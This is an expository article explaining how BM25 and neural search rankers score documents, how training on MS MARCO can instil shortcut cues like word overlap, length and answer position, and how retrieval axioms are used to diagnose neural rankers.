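# Shortcut features in neural search rankers: word overlap, document length and position

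## How search rankers turn a query and a document into a score

A search ranker is a program that orders documents by how relevant they appear to be to a query. For decades the standard ranker was BM25, a hand-written formula that gives a document credit for each word it shares with the query. Search engines now also use neural rankers, which are neural networks trained on examples of which documents answer which queries. A neural ranker can match a question to an answer that shares none of its words, and neural rankers outperform BM25 by wide margins on standard tests. They may also respond to surface properties, such as how many of the query's words a document repeats, how long it is, where the answer appears in it, and what general type of document it is. A cue is any measurable property that can change a ranker's score. Some cues are good evidence of relevance, while others are shortcuts,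 which predict relevance in the training data but mislead the ranker when that correlation breaks. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a ranker computes a score. BM25 is the easiest place to start because all of its cues are visible in the formula.

### BM25

Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others developed the theory behind BM25 in the 1970s and 1980s, and the Okapi search system at London's City University was the first to use the formula. It treats a document as a bag of words, counting the query's words in the document and disregarding their order. ("Document" here means whatever unit of text the system returns, which may be a web page or a single passage.) The score of a document *d* for a query *q* is

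$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \,\in\, q \cap d} \text{idf}(t) \cdot \frac{tf}{tf + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* that appear in both the query and the document. The term frequency *tf* is the number of times *t* occurs in the document, |*d*| is the document's length, and *L* is the average document length in the collection. *Complement Lexical Retrieval Model with Semantic Residual Embeddings* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula, but with an older and more general rarity weight in place of idf. Some versions multiply the numerator by *k*₁ + 1, which does not change the order of documents.

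Engineers can tune the constants *k*₁ and *b*. *Class BM25Similarity*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source search library Apache Lucene, gives defaults of *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75.

For a document of exactly average length, the bracket equals 1 and the fraction reduces to *tf*/(*tf* + *k*₁). One occurrence of a query word gives 1/2.2, or about 0.45, three give 0.71, and ten give 0.89. Each further occurrence adds less, and the fraction never reaches 1. This is called saturation, and *k*₁ sets how quickly it happens. The reasoning is that a document either is or is not about the thing a word names. Repetition makes it more likely that the document is about that thing, but the count is only limited evidence.

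The parameter *b* controls how strongly the score is corrected for document length. At three times the average length, the bracket becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5, and *k*₁ times 2.5 is 3, so three occurrences now give 3/(3 + 3) = 0.50 instead of 0.71. With *b* = 0, length would have no effect, and with *b* = 1 the correction would apply in full. The designers chose a partial correction because documents run long for different reasons. A long document may be wordy, which inflates every count and calls for a discount, or it may cover more material, in which case the extra occurrences are real evidence of relevance.

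| Occurrences of the word | Half the average length | Average length | Three times the average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Inverse document frequency, or idf, gives rarer words more weight. Lucene computes it as log(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, "otter" would get a weight of about 9.08 if it occurred in 1,000 of them, and "diet" would get about 4.61 if it occurred in 88,000. A word in half of all passages would get only 0.69.

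For the query "otter diet", a passage of average length that contains "otter" three times and "diet" once scores 9.08 × 0.71 + 4.61 × 0.45, or about 8.6. A passage of average length that contains "otter" ten times but not "diet" scores 8.1, so saturation puts the passage with both words ahead. If the first passage had the same counts but were three times the average length, its score would drop to 5.7.

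The calculation ignores word order and where in the document the answer appears. A passage about what river mammals eat also scores zero if it contains neither "otter" nor "diet", however well it answers the query. Search researchers call this vocabulary mismatch, and it was the main reason to try neural networks.

### What neural rankers take as input

Neural rankers differ mostly in how much of the query and the document the network processes together. A dense retriever processes them separately, turning each into a vector (a list of numbers), and then compares the two vectors. Gao and colleagues built theirs on BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. BERT produces a vector for every word piece (a word or a fragment of one). Their retriever averages these into one vector for the query and one for the document, and the score is the dot product of the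 two.

Because document vectors do not depend on the query, the system can compute them all in advance. At search time it encodes only the query and finds the document vectors that score highest against it, which specialised software can do across millions of vectors in milliseconds. The drawback is that every document must be compressed into a vector of the same size, whether it has twenty words or four hundred. Gao and colleagues argue that one vector per text loses the word-level detail that accurate retrieval needs.

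ColBERT, which Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia introduced in 2020, keeps more of that detail. It also encodes query and document separately, but it stores one vector per word piece. For each word piece of the query it finds the best-matching word piece in the document, and it adds up those best matches:

$$s(q,d) = \sum_{i} \max_{j}\; \mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$$

This method resembles BM25 in outline, adding up credit for each query word that has a match in the document. But the match can be a different word, since the vectors for "diet" and "eats" can be close together.

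A cross-encoder reads the query and document as one text. Every word piece of the query can interact with every word piece of the document inside the network, which then outputs one relevance score. An early example is monoBERT, which Rodrigo Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho built in 2019. Its successor, MonoT5, gives a language model the query, the document and the word "Relevant:". The model predicts "true" or "false" as the next word, and the probability of "true" is the score. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) describes both models in a comparison of 22 ranking methods. The design does not specify which properties of the text the network should use. The network could learn something close to BM25's counting, something far better, or a mixture, and the score alone does not show which.

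Cross-encoders also have an input limit. In the *Project Greenhouse* experiments, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) cut documents at 512 word pieces, so an answer beyond that point could not affect the score.

Large language models can rank without any special training for the task, from a written instruction. Researchers prompt them in several ways:

- Pointwise prompting presents one document at a time and takes the model's confidence in a "yes" as the score.
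- Pairwise prompting presents two documents and requests the better one. A document earns a point for each win and half a point for each tie. Comparing every pair among 100 documents takes 4,950 comparisons, so practical versions use sorting methods that skip most of them.
- Listwise prompting presents many numbered documents at once and requests an ordering.

Listwise prompts quickly grow long, so the model usually ranks candidates in a sliding window. With 100 documents, a window of 20 and a step of 10, the model orders the bottom 20, then the window moves up ten places and strong candidates rise with it. Nine calls cover the list. The order of candidates in the prompt is a new cue, separate from the position of the answer within a document. Abdallah and colleagues rate sensitivity to candidate order as high for listwise methods, medium for pairwise and low for pointwise.

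### Two stages

The more closely a ranker compares a query with a document, the more computation it needs. A cross-encoder would have to run 8.8 million times to score 8.8 million passages for a single query. BM25 avoids most of this work with an index that lists the documents containing each word, and a dense retriever does so with stored document vectors. Search systems therefore use a fast first stage to search the whole collection and return a short list, often of 100 documents, which a reranker (a cross-encoder or a large language model) then reorders.

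A reranker can only reorder the documents it receives from the first stage. When that stage is BM25, a document that contains none of the query's words never reaches the neural network, even if the network would have given it a high score.

### Scoring a ranking

Researchers evaluate rankings mostly with nDCG@10 and, where only the top result matters, with P@1. For nDCG@10, human assessors first grade documents, for example from 0 (irrelevant) to 3. In one common version, each of the top ten results contributes its grade divided by log₂(rank + 1), so first place counts in full, second place counts 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. The total is divided by the total for the best possible ordering. If the top three results have grades 3, 0 and 2 and nothing else is relevant, the total is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, the ideal order gives 3 + 1.26 = 4.26, and nDCG@10 is 0.94. P@1 is the share of queries for which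 the top result is correct. Abdallah and colleagues report this kind of figure as Top-1 accuracy. On Natural Questions, a set of real questions from Google users, BM25 put a correct passage first for 23.5% of questions, and a trained reranker called RankT5 raised that to 47.2%.

A BM25 first stage limits the nDCG@10 that a reranker can reach. To measure this limit, Lin and colleagues took BM25's top 100 documents for each query and sorted them by the human grades, which is the best any reranker could do with those lists. This perfect reordering averaged 0.789 on the 2019 to 2023 test queries of the TREC Deep Learning track, an annual exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It averaged 0.735 on seven collections from BEIR, a benchmark that spans subjects from finance to Covid-19 research. Both averages are below the maximum of 1 because BM25 left relevant documents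 out of the top 100.

### Training on MS MARCO

Most neural rankers are trained on MS MARCO, Microsoft's collection of real search queries with passages marked as relevant. Gao and colleagues describe the passage version as 8.8 million passages with about half a million training pairs of a query and a passage that answers it. Each query has one marked passage on average.

Training also needs negatives, which are wrong answers taken from the other passages. In Gao and colleagues' account of the usual method, each training example is a triplet of a query, its marked passage *d*⁺ and a negative *d*⁻. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, max(0, *m* − *s*(*q*, *d*⁺) + *s*(*q*, *d*⁻)), which is zero once the marked passage outscores the negative by at least the margin *m*. With a margin of 1, a marked passage scoring 3.0 and a negative scoring 2.5 give a loss of 0.5, so training widens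 the gap. Lin and colleagues use a related loss that compares one marked passage with a group of negatives at once, and their training data have about 30 negatives per query.

The choice of negatives affects what the network learns. A randomly drawn passage rarely shares many words with the query, so a network could tell it from the right answer by word overlap alone. Overlap helps much less when the negative comes from BM25's top results, because that passage shares many words with the query but is labelled as wrong. Gao and colleagues tested the difference in a system that adds a BM25 score to a dense retriever's score. On the 43 TREC queries of 2019, the system reached an nDCG@10 of 0.699 when trained on BM25's mistakes but only 0.553 with random negatives, which was below the 0.594 of a dense retriever alone. The researchers said they wanted to keep the network from "relearning" what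 BM25 already captures.

The labels are also incomplete. MS MARCO marks about one passage per query as relevant, but for the same 43 TREC queries professional assessors found an average of 94 relevant documents each. Many negatives in MS MARCO training are therefore probably good answers that nobody marked, and one would expect to find them among BM25's top results. The main training set in Lin and colleagues' work, RLHN-250K, tries to correct this. A small language model flags suspicious negatives, a stronger one checks them, and those confirmed as relevant become positives. MS MARCO supplies 55% of that set and six other collections the rest. When Lin and colleagues trained the same network on uncorrected MS MARCO data only, nDCG@10 fell from 0.641 to 0.618 on the TREC queries and from 0.544 to 0.470 on BEIR. The two training sets also differ in size and mix of sources, so the gap cannot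 be attributed to relabelling alone.

### Which rankers are in use in 2026

All of these types are still around. Lin and colleagues' comparison from October 2026 is the most useful snapshot for rerankers, because every system in it reorders the same BM25 top 100. These are mean nDCG@10 scores for a selection:

| Ranker | Type | TREC 2019–2023 | BEIR (seven collections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, no reranking | Formula | 0.393 | 0.398 |
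| MonoT5 (3 billion parameters) | Cross-encoder | 0.604 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3-Reranker (4 billion) | Cross-encoder | 0.615 | 0.541 |
| Gaggle (3 billion) | Cross-encoder | 0.641 | 0.547 |
| Jina-Reranker-v3 (0.6 billion) | Listwise, trained for ranking | 0.611 | 0.511 |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion) | Listwise prompt to a general model | 0.637 | 0.548 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (size undisclosed) | Listwise prompt to a general model | 0.653 | 0.572 |
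| Perfect reordering | Upper limit | 0.789 | 0.735 |

Lin and colleagues trained their own model, Gaggle, from scratch. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has the best averages, but on TREC it leads Gaggle by only 0.012. That lead is still larger than the variation of about 0.001 between repeated training runs of Gaggle. On the 2019 queries alone, Gaggle scores higher, at 0.757 against 0.750.

Language models do not always outperform older cross-encoders at reranking. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a test of 20 reranker set-ups on 93 queries, in which older cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO scored between 0.478 and 0.490, while a listwise language model scored at most 0.405. The paper attributes the older models' advantage over newer trained rerankers to the style of its queries. With only 93 queries, I would not read much into the exact ordering, but the test does show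 that MS MARCO cross-encoders remain competitive.

Small models also remain in use because they need less computing time. Abdallah and colleagues timed rerankers on 148 queries about events after April 2025 and measured their mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, scaled to 100). A small MiniLM reranker took 27 seconds and scored 71.6. A listwise method using a one-billion-parameter Llama model took more than 53 minutes and scored 60.4.

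The largest models can now rerank the whole short list at once. In *Re3Rank* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each received a question and all 50 candidate passages in a single call and returned the ten most useful. Microsoft, Google Cloud, NVIDIA, Cohere, Voyage AI and Jina AI all sell reranking as a service or a deployable component. Lin and colleagues list BM25, dense retrievers, outside search services and mixtures of these as sources of first-stage candidates. Their comparison leaves out ColBERT, but Abdallah and colleagues tested it as a reranker. It scored 0.690 on the 2019 TREC queries, slightly below monoBERT at 0.705.

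## What makes a ranking cue a shortcut

A ranker that detects whether a passage answers the query can get the same nDCG@10 as one that favours passages sharing many words with the query. If most passages that share many words with the query also contain the answer, the two rankers will order a benchmark's documents in much the same way.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe this pattern across machine learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned the objects' location instead of their shape.

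### The definition

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fails when the source changes. The intended rule works in all three cases. A test set from the same source as the training data therefore cannot expose a shortcut. This is a problem for search because the TREC Deep Learning queries run over the same MS MARCO passages that supply the training examples. BEIR's collections come from other sources, but they differ from MS MARCO in topic, query style and document length all at once, so a low BEIR score does not show which cue is responsible.

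This definition covers whole decision rules, but ranking needs one for single cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) supplies most of it. Some features are relevant to solving a given task. A correlation in the data between any other feature and the right answer is spurious, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The terminology is unsettled. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that "spurious" can mean either that a feature does not cause the label or that the correlation is fragile, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

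A workable definition is that a cue is a shortcut for a ranker if it predicts relevance in the training data, the ranker's scores depend on it, and the ranker puts documents in the wrong order when the cue no longer predicts relevance. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the example of bird photographs, where water in the background is a shortcut if the task is to identify the bird but the relevant feature if the task is to identify its habitat.

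### Four properties of a cue

Complaints about ranking cues often run together four properties:

- The ranker uses the cue, so a change in the cue changes the score.
- The use is unwarranted, because the cue carries more weight than its connection with relevance justifies.
- The cue is cheap, which means that an author can change it without making the page more useful.
- The use is hidden, so the search engine's operator cannot easily tell that it is happening.

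Whether a model uses a cue and whether it should use it need separate evidence. The most direct test of use is to change only the cue. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model counterfactually invariant if changing irrelevant parts of the input doesn't change its predictions. Their test can show whether a model uses a cue, but somebody must already have decided whether the cue is relevant. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, starts with real examples that contain the cue but whose correct label contradicts it. It checks whether the model still predicts the cue's usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent. This is only a screen, since the cue may occur together with some other feature, so *UNMASK* then uses edited texts to test the features that pass.

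Whether a ranker is justified in using a cue depends on what people count as relevant, which for search means the assessors' grades. Cues also differ in how easily a document's author can add them. Adding a query word takes seconds, while adding a correct answer requires knowing it. Geirhos and colleagues treat an edit that changes a prediction but not the meaning of the input as a sign of something like shortcut learning.

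A ranking cue is a shortcut if the ranker uses it without warrant. How easily page authors can change the cue and whether its use is hidden affect how much harm it can do, but they aren't part of the definition. These properties don't always occur together. BM25 openly uses word counts, which page authors can easily change. A title that states the page's topic is also easy to write, but a ranker may be right to reward it. Dense retrievers tend to favour evidence near the start of a document, as *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found by moving the same sentence around, and nobody could have identified that preference from the model's design.

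### Four pages for one query

The query is again "otter diet", with the word weights from the BM25 example (9.08 for "otter" and 4.61 for "diet"). The long page in the last row gives the same answer as the short page above it, in more words.

| Page | Answers the query? | Occurrences of each query word | Length relative to average | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and repeats the query's words | Yes | 3 | 1 | 9.8 |
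| Repeats the words without answering | No | 3 | 1 | 9.8 |
| Answers in other words | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Short, full answer | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| Long, same answer | Yes | 6 | 3 | 9.1 |

A page that answers the query and repeats its words deserves a high score, but that score doesn't show whether the ranker recognized the answer or only matched the words, since either would favor the page. Such pages are common enough to make word overlap a useful cue. In *Hyperlink-induced Pre-training for Passage Retrieval in Open-domain Question Answering* (2022), retrievers were more likely to return passages containing the answer when the question and passage shared more words.

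The page that repeats the query's words without answering the query can show whether a ranker is responding to word overlap or to the answer. BM25 gives this page 9.8, the same score as the page with the answer. A neural ranker that also scores the two pages equally is relying on overlap where it isn't evidence of relevance, and an author can write such a page with almost no effort.

When a page answers the query "otter diet" in other words, whether a ranker's preference for exact words is a shortcut depends on how strong it is. Some preference is reasonable, because a page about what "river mammals" eat may be about mink. But if the ranker puts the page that answers the query below one that only repeats "otter diet", it has given word overlap more weight than the answer. A low score alone would be weaker evidence, since the ranker might not know that otters are river mammals.

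Length is harder to judge, because a long document may be wordy or may cover more material. Robertson and Walker called these the verbosity and scope hypotheses in 1994, and *A Polya Urn Document Language Model for Improved Information Retrieval* (2015) describes verbosity as an aspect of length independent of relevance. *Two-Stage Document Length Normalization for Information Retrieval* (2015) applies the distinction by dividing a word's count by the document's verbosity, so that a wide-ranging document is not penalized for its length as a wordy one is.

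The two pages in the table differ only in verbosity. The long page is six times the length of the short one and uses each query word six times as often. BM25 scores the long page higher, 9.1 to 7.8, because it only partly corrects for length. With a full correction (*b* = 1), the two would tie at 8.6. If relevance means only "does this page answer the question?", neither page should rank above the other. An operator who also wants to save readers' time could justify ranking the short page higher, but would need different relevance grades to train and test that preference.

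### Overlap as evidence and as shortcut

Word overlap can be both good evidence and a shortcut in the same model. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) explains how, using two probabilities. For an example that has both the feature and the label, the probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were different. For an example that has neither, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

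Joshi and colleagues take their example from language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", and the two share most of their words. If "teacher" replaces "actor" in the conclusion, it no longer follows. Overlap is therefore close to necessary but not sufficient, because many pairs of sentences share their words and differ in meaning. Joshi and colleagues argue that a good model should depend on such a feature, and that this dependence is a problem only when the model ignores the other evidence it needs.

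Overlap is less necessary in search, since a page can answer the query in other words, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose 80% of answering pages contain the query's words and 50% of other candidates do. The words are 1.6 times as common among answers, so a ranker that ignored them would lose useful information. Now suppose authors add the words to more non-answering pages, until 90% contain them. The ratio drops to 0.89, which makes the words slight evidence against relevance. The trained ranker still gives them the same weight, so it now ranks the wrong pages higher. A ranker that also checked for the answer, and let that check override the overlap, would still work after the change.

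Tests of this kind can exaggerate the problem. Joshi and colleagues trained BERT on a standard inference dataset and tested it on HANS, a set in which every pair has complete word overlap. BERT was right on 99.2% of the pairs where the conclusion follows and 12.9% of those where it does not. On high-overlap pairs from the ordinary data, it was right on 82.5% of those where the conclusion does not follow. HANS uses constructions that are rare in the ordinary data, so part of the failure may come from unfamiliar grammar. A search test needs plainly written non-answering pages, or its results will not separate reliance on overlap from difficulty in reading.

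### How training creates a shortcut

Nothing in ranker training singles out surface cues. The loss rewards anything that separates relevant passages from negatives. To see this in a formula, let the score be linear, *s* = *wx* + *r*, where *x* is 1 if the document has the cue and 0 if not, *w* is the cue's weight and *r* is the credit from everything else. For one positive and one negative, the contrastive loss is −log *p*, where

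$$p = \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + e^{s^-}}$$

is the probability that the model gives to the positive. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives*, train dense retrievers with this loss in the equivalent form log(1 + *e*^(*s*⁻ − *s*⁺)). The loss changes with the score gap *s*⁺ − *s*⁻ at the rate −(1 − *p*), and the gap changes with *w* at the rate *x*⁺ − *x*⁻. The gradient is the product:

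$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -(1-p)(x^+ - x^-)$$

Gradient descent raises the weight *w* whenever the positive has the cue and the negative lacks it. With many negatives, the InfoNCE loss described in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) instead compares *x*⁺ with the average cue value over all candidates, weighted by the probability the model gives each.

Suppose the cue appears in 80% of positives and 50% of negatives, and each positive is paired with a negative at random. Before training, *w* = 0, and *p* = 0.5 if the other evidence is equal.

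| Positive has the cue | Negative has the cue | Share of pairs | *x*⁺ − *x*⁻ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 40% | 1 | −0.5 |
| No | Yes | 10% | −1 | +0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is −0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = −0.15, so the weight grows. If the cue is the model's only feature, growth stops at *w* = ln 4, or about 1.39. There, the gradient from the 40% of training pairs in which only the answering page has the cue cancels the gradient from the 10% in which only the other page has it. At that weight, the model ranks the wrong page higher in the 10%, giving the answering page a probability of only 0.2. The average loss is still lower than at *w* = 0 because the weight helps on the 40%.

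If the cue is balanced, so that it appears in 50% of positives and 50% of negatives, the two kinds of informative pair each make up 25% of pairs, their gradients cancel, and the weight stays at zero. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally, for an idealised version of the loss, that the best possible encoder discards any feature that positives and negatives always share. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) hypothesises that the same explanation applies to answer position, and finds that retrievers' preferences followed the positions in their training data.

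The gap in word overlap between relevant and irrelevant passages depends partly on how people collect the data. *Navigating Shortcuts* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling introduces, and overlap has both kinds. Answers tend to repeat words from the question, but sampling can also raise overlap. In *PolQA* (2022), a Polish question-answering dataset, relevant passages that annotators found by hand contained 35.6% of the question's words on average, against 51.5% for those from a lexical retriever. The retriever's irrelevant passages contained 47.9%, so overlap barely separated them from its relevant ones.

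A gap can also reverse. *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that BM25 negatives are biased towards exact term matching. If 95% of negatives had the cue, the first gradient would be −0.5 × (0.8 − 0.95) = +0.075, and training would push the weight below zero. The ranker would learn to lower a document's score for sharing words with the query, which is also a shortcut. *NAIL* (2023) reports that adding more BM25 negatives improved a retriever on MS MARCO and made it worse on BEIR. A reversed overlap cue would explain that result, though *NAIL* did not test for one.

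The factor 1 − *p* somewhat limits how strongly training reinforces a cue. Once other evidence gives the positive a probability of 0.95, the average gradient in the 80/50 example shrinks from −0.15 to about −0.015. *TriSampler* (2024) reports the same effect in dense retrieval, where randomly drawn negatives score so low that their gradients almost vanish. However, a model that can recognise answers may still rely on cues.

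Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that a classifier can rely on a less predictive feature even when a perfectly predictive one is available. They trained a linear classifier on one feature that always determined the label and a second, ten times larger in scale, that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The classifier fitted all 1,000 training examples, but its accuracy fell below 40%, worse than guessing, when they reversed the second feature's correlation with the label. The larger feature needs only a small weight to have a big effect, so the classifier relied on it and used random noise to memorise the exceptions. The experiment tested classification, not ranking, but the mechanism depends on a cue's scale in the input as well as on how well it predicts.

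Balancing the data does not always solve the problem either. Joshi and colleagues found that for features like overlap, which the right answer partly depends on, performance still varied with the feature after balanced training.

### The claim as four premises

The claim that learned relevance inherits the exploitable signals of older search formulas, and makes them harder to see, requires all four properties at once:

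1. Neural rankers use the old cues.
2. Relevance does not justify that use.
3. Authors can move the cues without improving the page.
4. Operators see the use less easily than they would in a formula.

If only the first premise holds, neural rankers have rediscovered sound evidence, and there is little to object to. If the first two hold but the third does not, rankers make mistakes that authors cannot easily exploit. A cue also counts as inherited only if the old formulas used it. BM25 ignores where in a document a word appears, so a preference for early answers cannot have come from it.

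The second premise is a matter of degree, and BM25 is the natural comparison. It gives the two pages that repeat "otter diet" the same score, whether or not they answer the query. A neural ranker could score the empty page too high and still be harder to fool than BM25.

The fourth premise is also comparative, because a ranker's dependence on a cue is harder to detect in a neural model than in BM25. Anyone can calculate from BM25's formula how much an extra occurrence of a word adds to the score. A neural ranker has no such term, and Geirhos and colleagues' argument about same-source tests implies that a good benchmark score will not reveal the dependence. An operator can edit pages and see how the scores change, but this requires running the model again for each edit and misses any cue that nobody thought to edit.

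## Testing neural rankers against the rules of classical retrieval

A neural ranker has no readable formula like BM25's, so researchers test it by examining its scores. They choose two documents that a simple rule, called a retrieval axiom, puts in order, and check whether the ranker's scores give the same order. Researchers wrote these axioms for formulas like BM25, so one would expect a neural ranker that relies on the same cues as those formulas to follow them.

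### The axioms

Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004), in *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, set out six rules that any reasonable ranking formula should follow. The rules treat a document as a bag of words and cover how often the query's words occur, how rare those words are, and how long the document is. Fang and Zhai added rules about word meaning in 2006. Four of the 2004 rules and one from 2006 come up most often in tests of neural rankers:

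- TFC1 rewards repetition. If two documents are equally long and one contains the query word more often, that document must score higher. For the query "otter", a 100-word page that uses the word three times must beat a 100-word page that uses it once.
- TFC2 makes each further occurrence worth less than the one before. At average length, BM25 gives a word that occurs once, twice and three times 0.45, 0.63 and 0.71 of its full weight, so the gains shrink from 0.17 to 0.09. A consequence is that, if "otter" and "diet" are equally rare, a page with each word once must beat an equally long page with "otter" twice. BM25 gives them 0.91 and 0.63.
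- LNC1 stops padding from helping. If somebody adds the word "Tuesday" to a page about otters, the longer page must not score higher for "otter diet".
- LNC2 limits the penalty for length. If somebody pastes a page after itself, the doubled page must not score lower than the original. In BM25, an average-length page with one "otter" goes from 0.45 to 0.49.
- STMC1 rewards related words. For the query "otter", a page consisting of the word "mink" must beat a page consisting of the word "bridge". BM25 gives both pages zero, so it breaks this rule.

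A ranking formula can be checked against a rule using only algebra. Fang and colleagues checked three formulas, including BM25, and found that none obeyed all six of their rules under all conditions. BM25's original rarity weight, log((*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)), is negative for a word that occurs in more than half of all documents. Another occurrence of that word therefore lowers the score, which breaks TFC1. Replacing the weight improved BM25's results on long, wordy queries, where such common words occur. Fang and colleagues concluded that formulas which obey the rules tend to rank better, but they described the rules as necessary but not sufficient. For LNC2, they also assumed that redundancy doesn't matter, although repeating a page's text gives the reader nothing new.

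### From axioms to test sets

Algebra can't show whether a neural ranker obeys an axiom. *An Axiomatic Approach to Diagnosing Neural IR Models* (Rennings, Moraes and Hauff, 2019) proposed testing the ranker on cases from a real collection that meet the axiom's conditions. Each case is a query with two documents, or three for TFC2, and together the cases form a diagnostic dataset. The ranker scores the documents, and its result is the fraction of cases in which the scores are in the order the axiom requires. A ranker that always obeys the axiom gets 1, and one that guesses gets about 0.5.

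Real text almost never meets the axioms' original conditions. Rennings and colleagues used WikiPassageQA, which has 4,154 questions about 861 Wikipedia articles cut into passages of six sentences. No case in it met the original conditions of any of the four axioms they chose. They extended the axioms to queries of any length and accepted documents of roughly equal length. For TFC1 that still produced only six cases, because one passage had to contain more occurrences of every query word. The final version requires at least as many occurrences of each query word and more of at least one. For the query "otter diet", a page that contains "otter" three times and "diet" once can therefore be compared with a page that contains "otter" twice and "diet" once. A page that contains "otter" once and "diet" twice can't be compared with either, because it has more occurrences of "diet" but fewer of "otter".

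After these changes, the three axioms that Rennings and colleagues tested on existing text gave between 42,000 and 3.5 million cases each. For LNC2 they had to make the documents by pasting passages together two, three or four times. The method is cheap because it needs no human relevance labels, but this also means that nobody has checked whether the document an axiom favours is the better one.

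Rennings and colleagues tested four pre-BERT neural models and reported that those that did better on the diagnostic datasets also tended to rank better. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, points out that in these results BM25 and another classical formula obeyed the axioms more often than the neural models did, yet two of the neural models ranked significantly better than the formulas. Four neural models provide only weak evidence of a positive relation, and it evidently doesn't hold when neural models are compared with formulas.

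### DistilBERT against query likelihood

Câmara and Hauff (2020), in *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, extended the method to nine axioms and applied it to DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter version of BERT. They trained it as a cross-encoder on web documents from the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track, with ten negatives for each relevant document. They compared it with query likelihood, an older formula that scores a document by the probability of producing the query by drawing words at random from that document. Like BM25, query likelihood counts words and ignores their order. It picked the top 100 documents for each query, and DistilBERT reordered them using only the first 512 word pieces of each, though the documents averaged 1,085 words.

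DistilBERT ranked better than query likelihood, with an nDCG of 0.363 against 0.263, a gain of 38%, but it followed the axioms far less often. The table gives the share of cases in which each ranker followed the axiom. The last column gives the share of labelled cases in which the axiom's order matched the human relevance labels, with the number of such cases in brackets.

| Axiom | What it favours | Cases | Query likelihood | DistilBERT | Matches human labels |
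|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFC1 | More occurrences of query words | 119,690 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.91 (1,416) |
| TFC2 | Shrinking gains from repetition | 10,682 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.29 (17) |
| M-TDC | More of the rarer query words | 13,871 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.82 (11) |
| LNC1 | Fewer words not in the query | 14,481,949 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 (138,399) |
| LNC2 | Not marking down a repeated document | 7,452 | 1.00 | 0.00 | not tested |
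| TP | Query words closer together | 3,010,246 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.18 (20,559) |
| STMC1 | Other words closer in meaning to the query | 319,579 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 (19,666) |
| STMC2 | Exact query words over more numerous related ones | 7,321,319 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.63 (70,829) |
| STMC3 | Exact query words over closer related ones | 217,104 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.35 (1,626) |

DistilBERT nearly always lowered a document's score when Câmara and Hauff pasted a second copy after the first, which violates LNC2. Their text says it satisfied the rule 6% of the time, while their table gives 0.00. They point out that lowering the score is defensible, since the second copy adds no information. They also kept repeated documents out of DistilBERT's training data.

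They describe the remaining results as hovering around 50%, or random choice. That fits five of the eight, but not the 0.61 on TFC1, which is well above chance over 119,690 cases, or the 0.39 on TFC2.

Câmara and Hauff also split the test queries into three groups of roughly equal size by how many of the query's words the relevant document contained. DistilBERT beat query likelihood in all three groups, by the widest margin where overlap was lowest. Its advantage on low-overlap queries is good evidence that it can match meaning without shared words, so its score of 0.50 on STMC1 looks odd. The researchers suggest that the way they measured meaning may be at fault. They gave each word one fixed vector and averaged the vectors over a document, whereas BERT gives a word a different vector in each context. They take the gain at high overlap as a sign that DistilBERT also uses exact matches. But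 a ranker that only recognised answers would also beat query likelihood there, so the split doesn't show whether DistilBERT uses overlap as a cue.

### What a failed axiom shows

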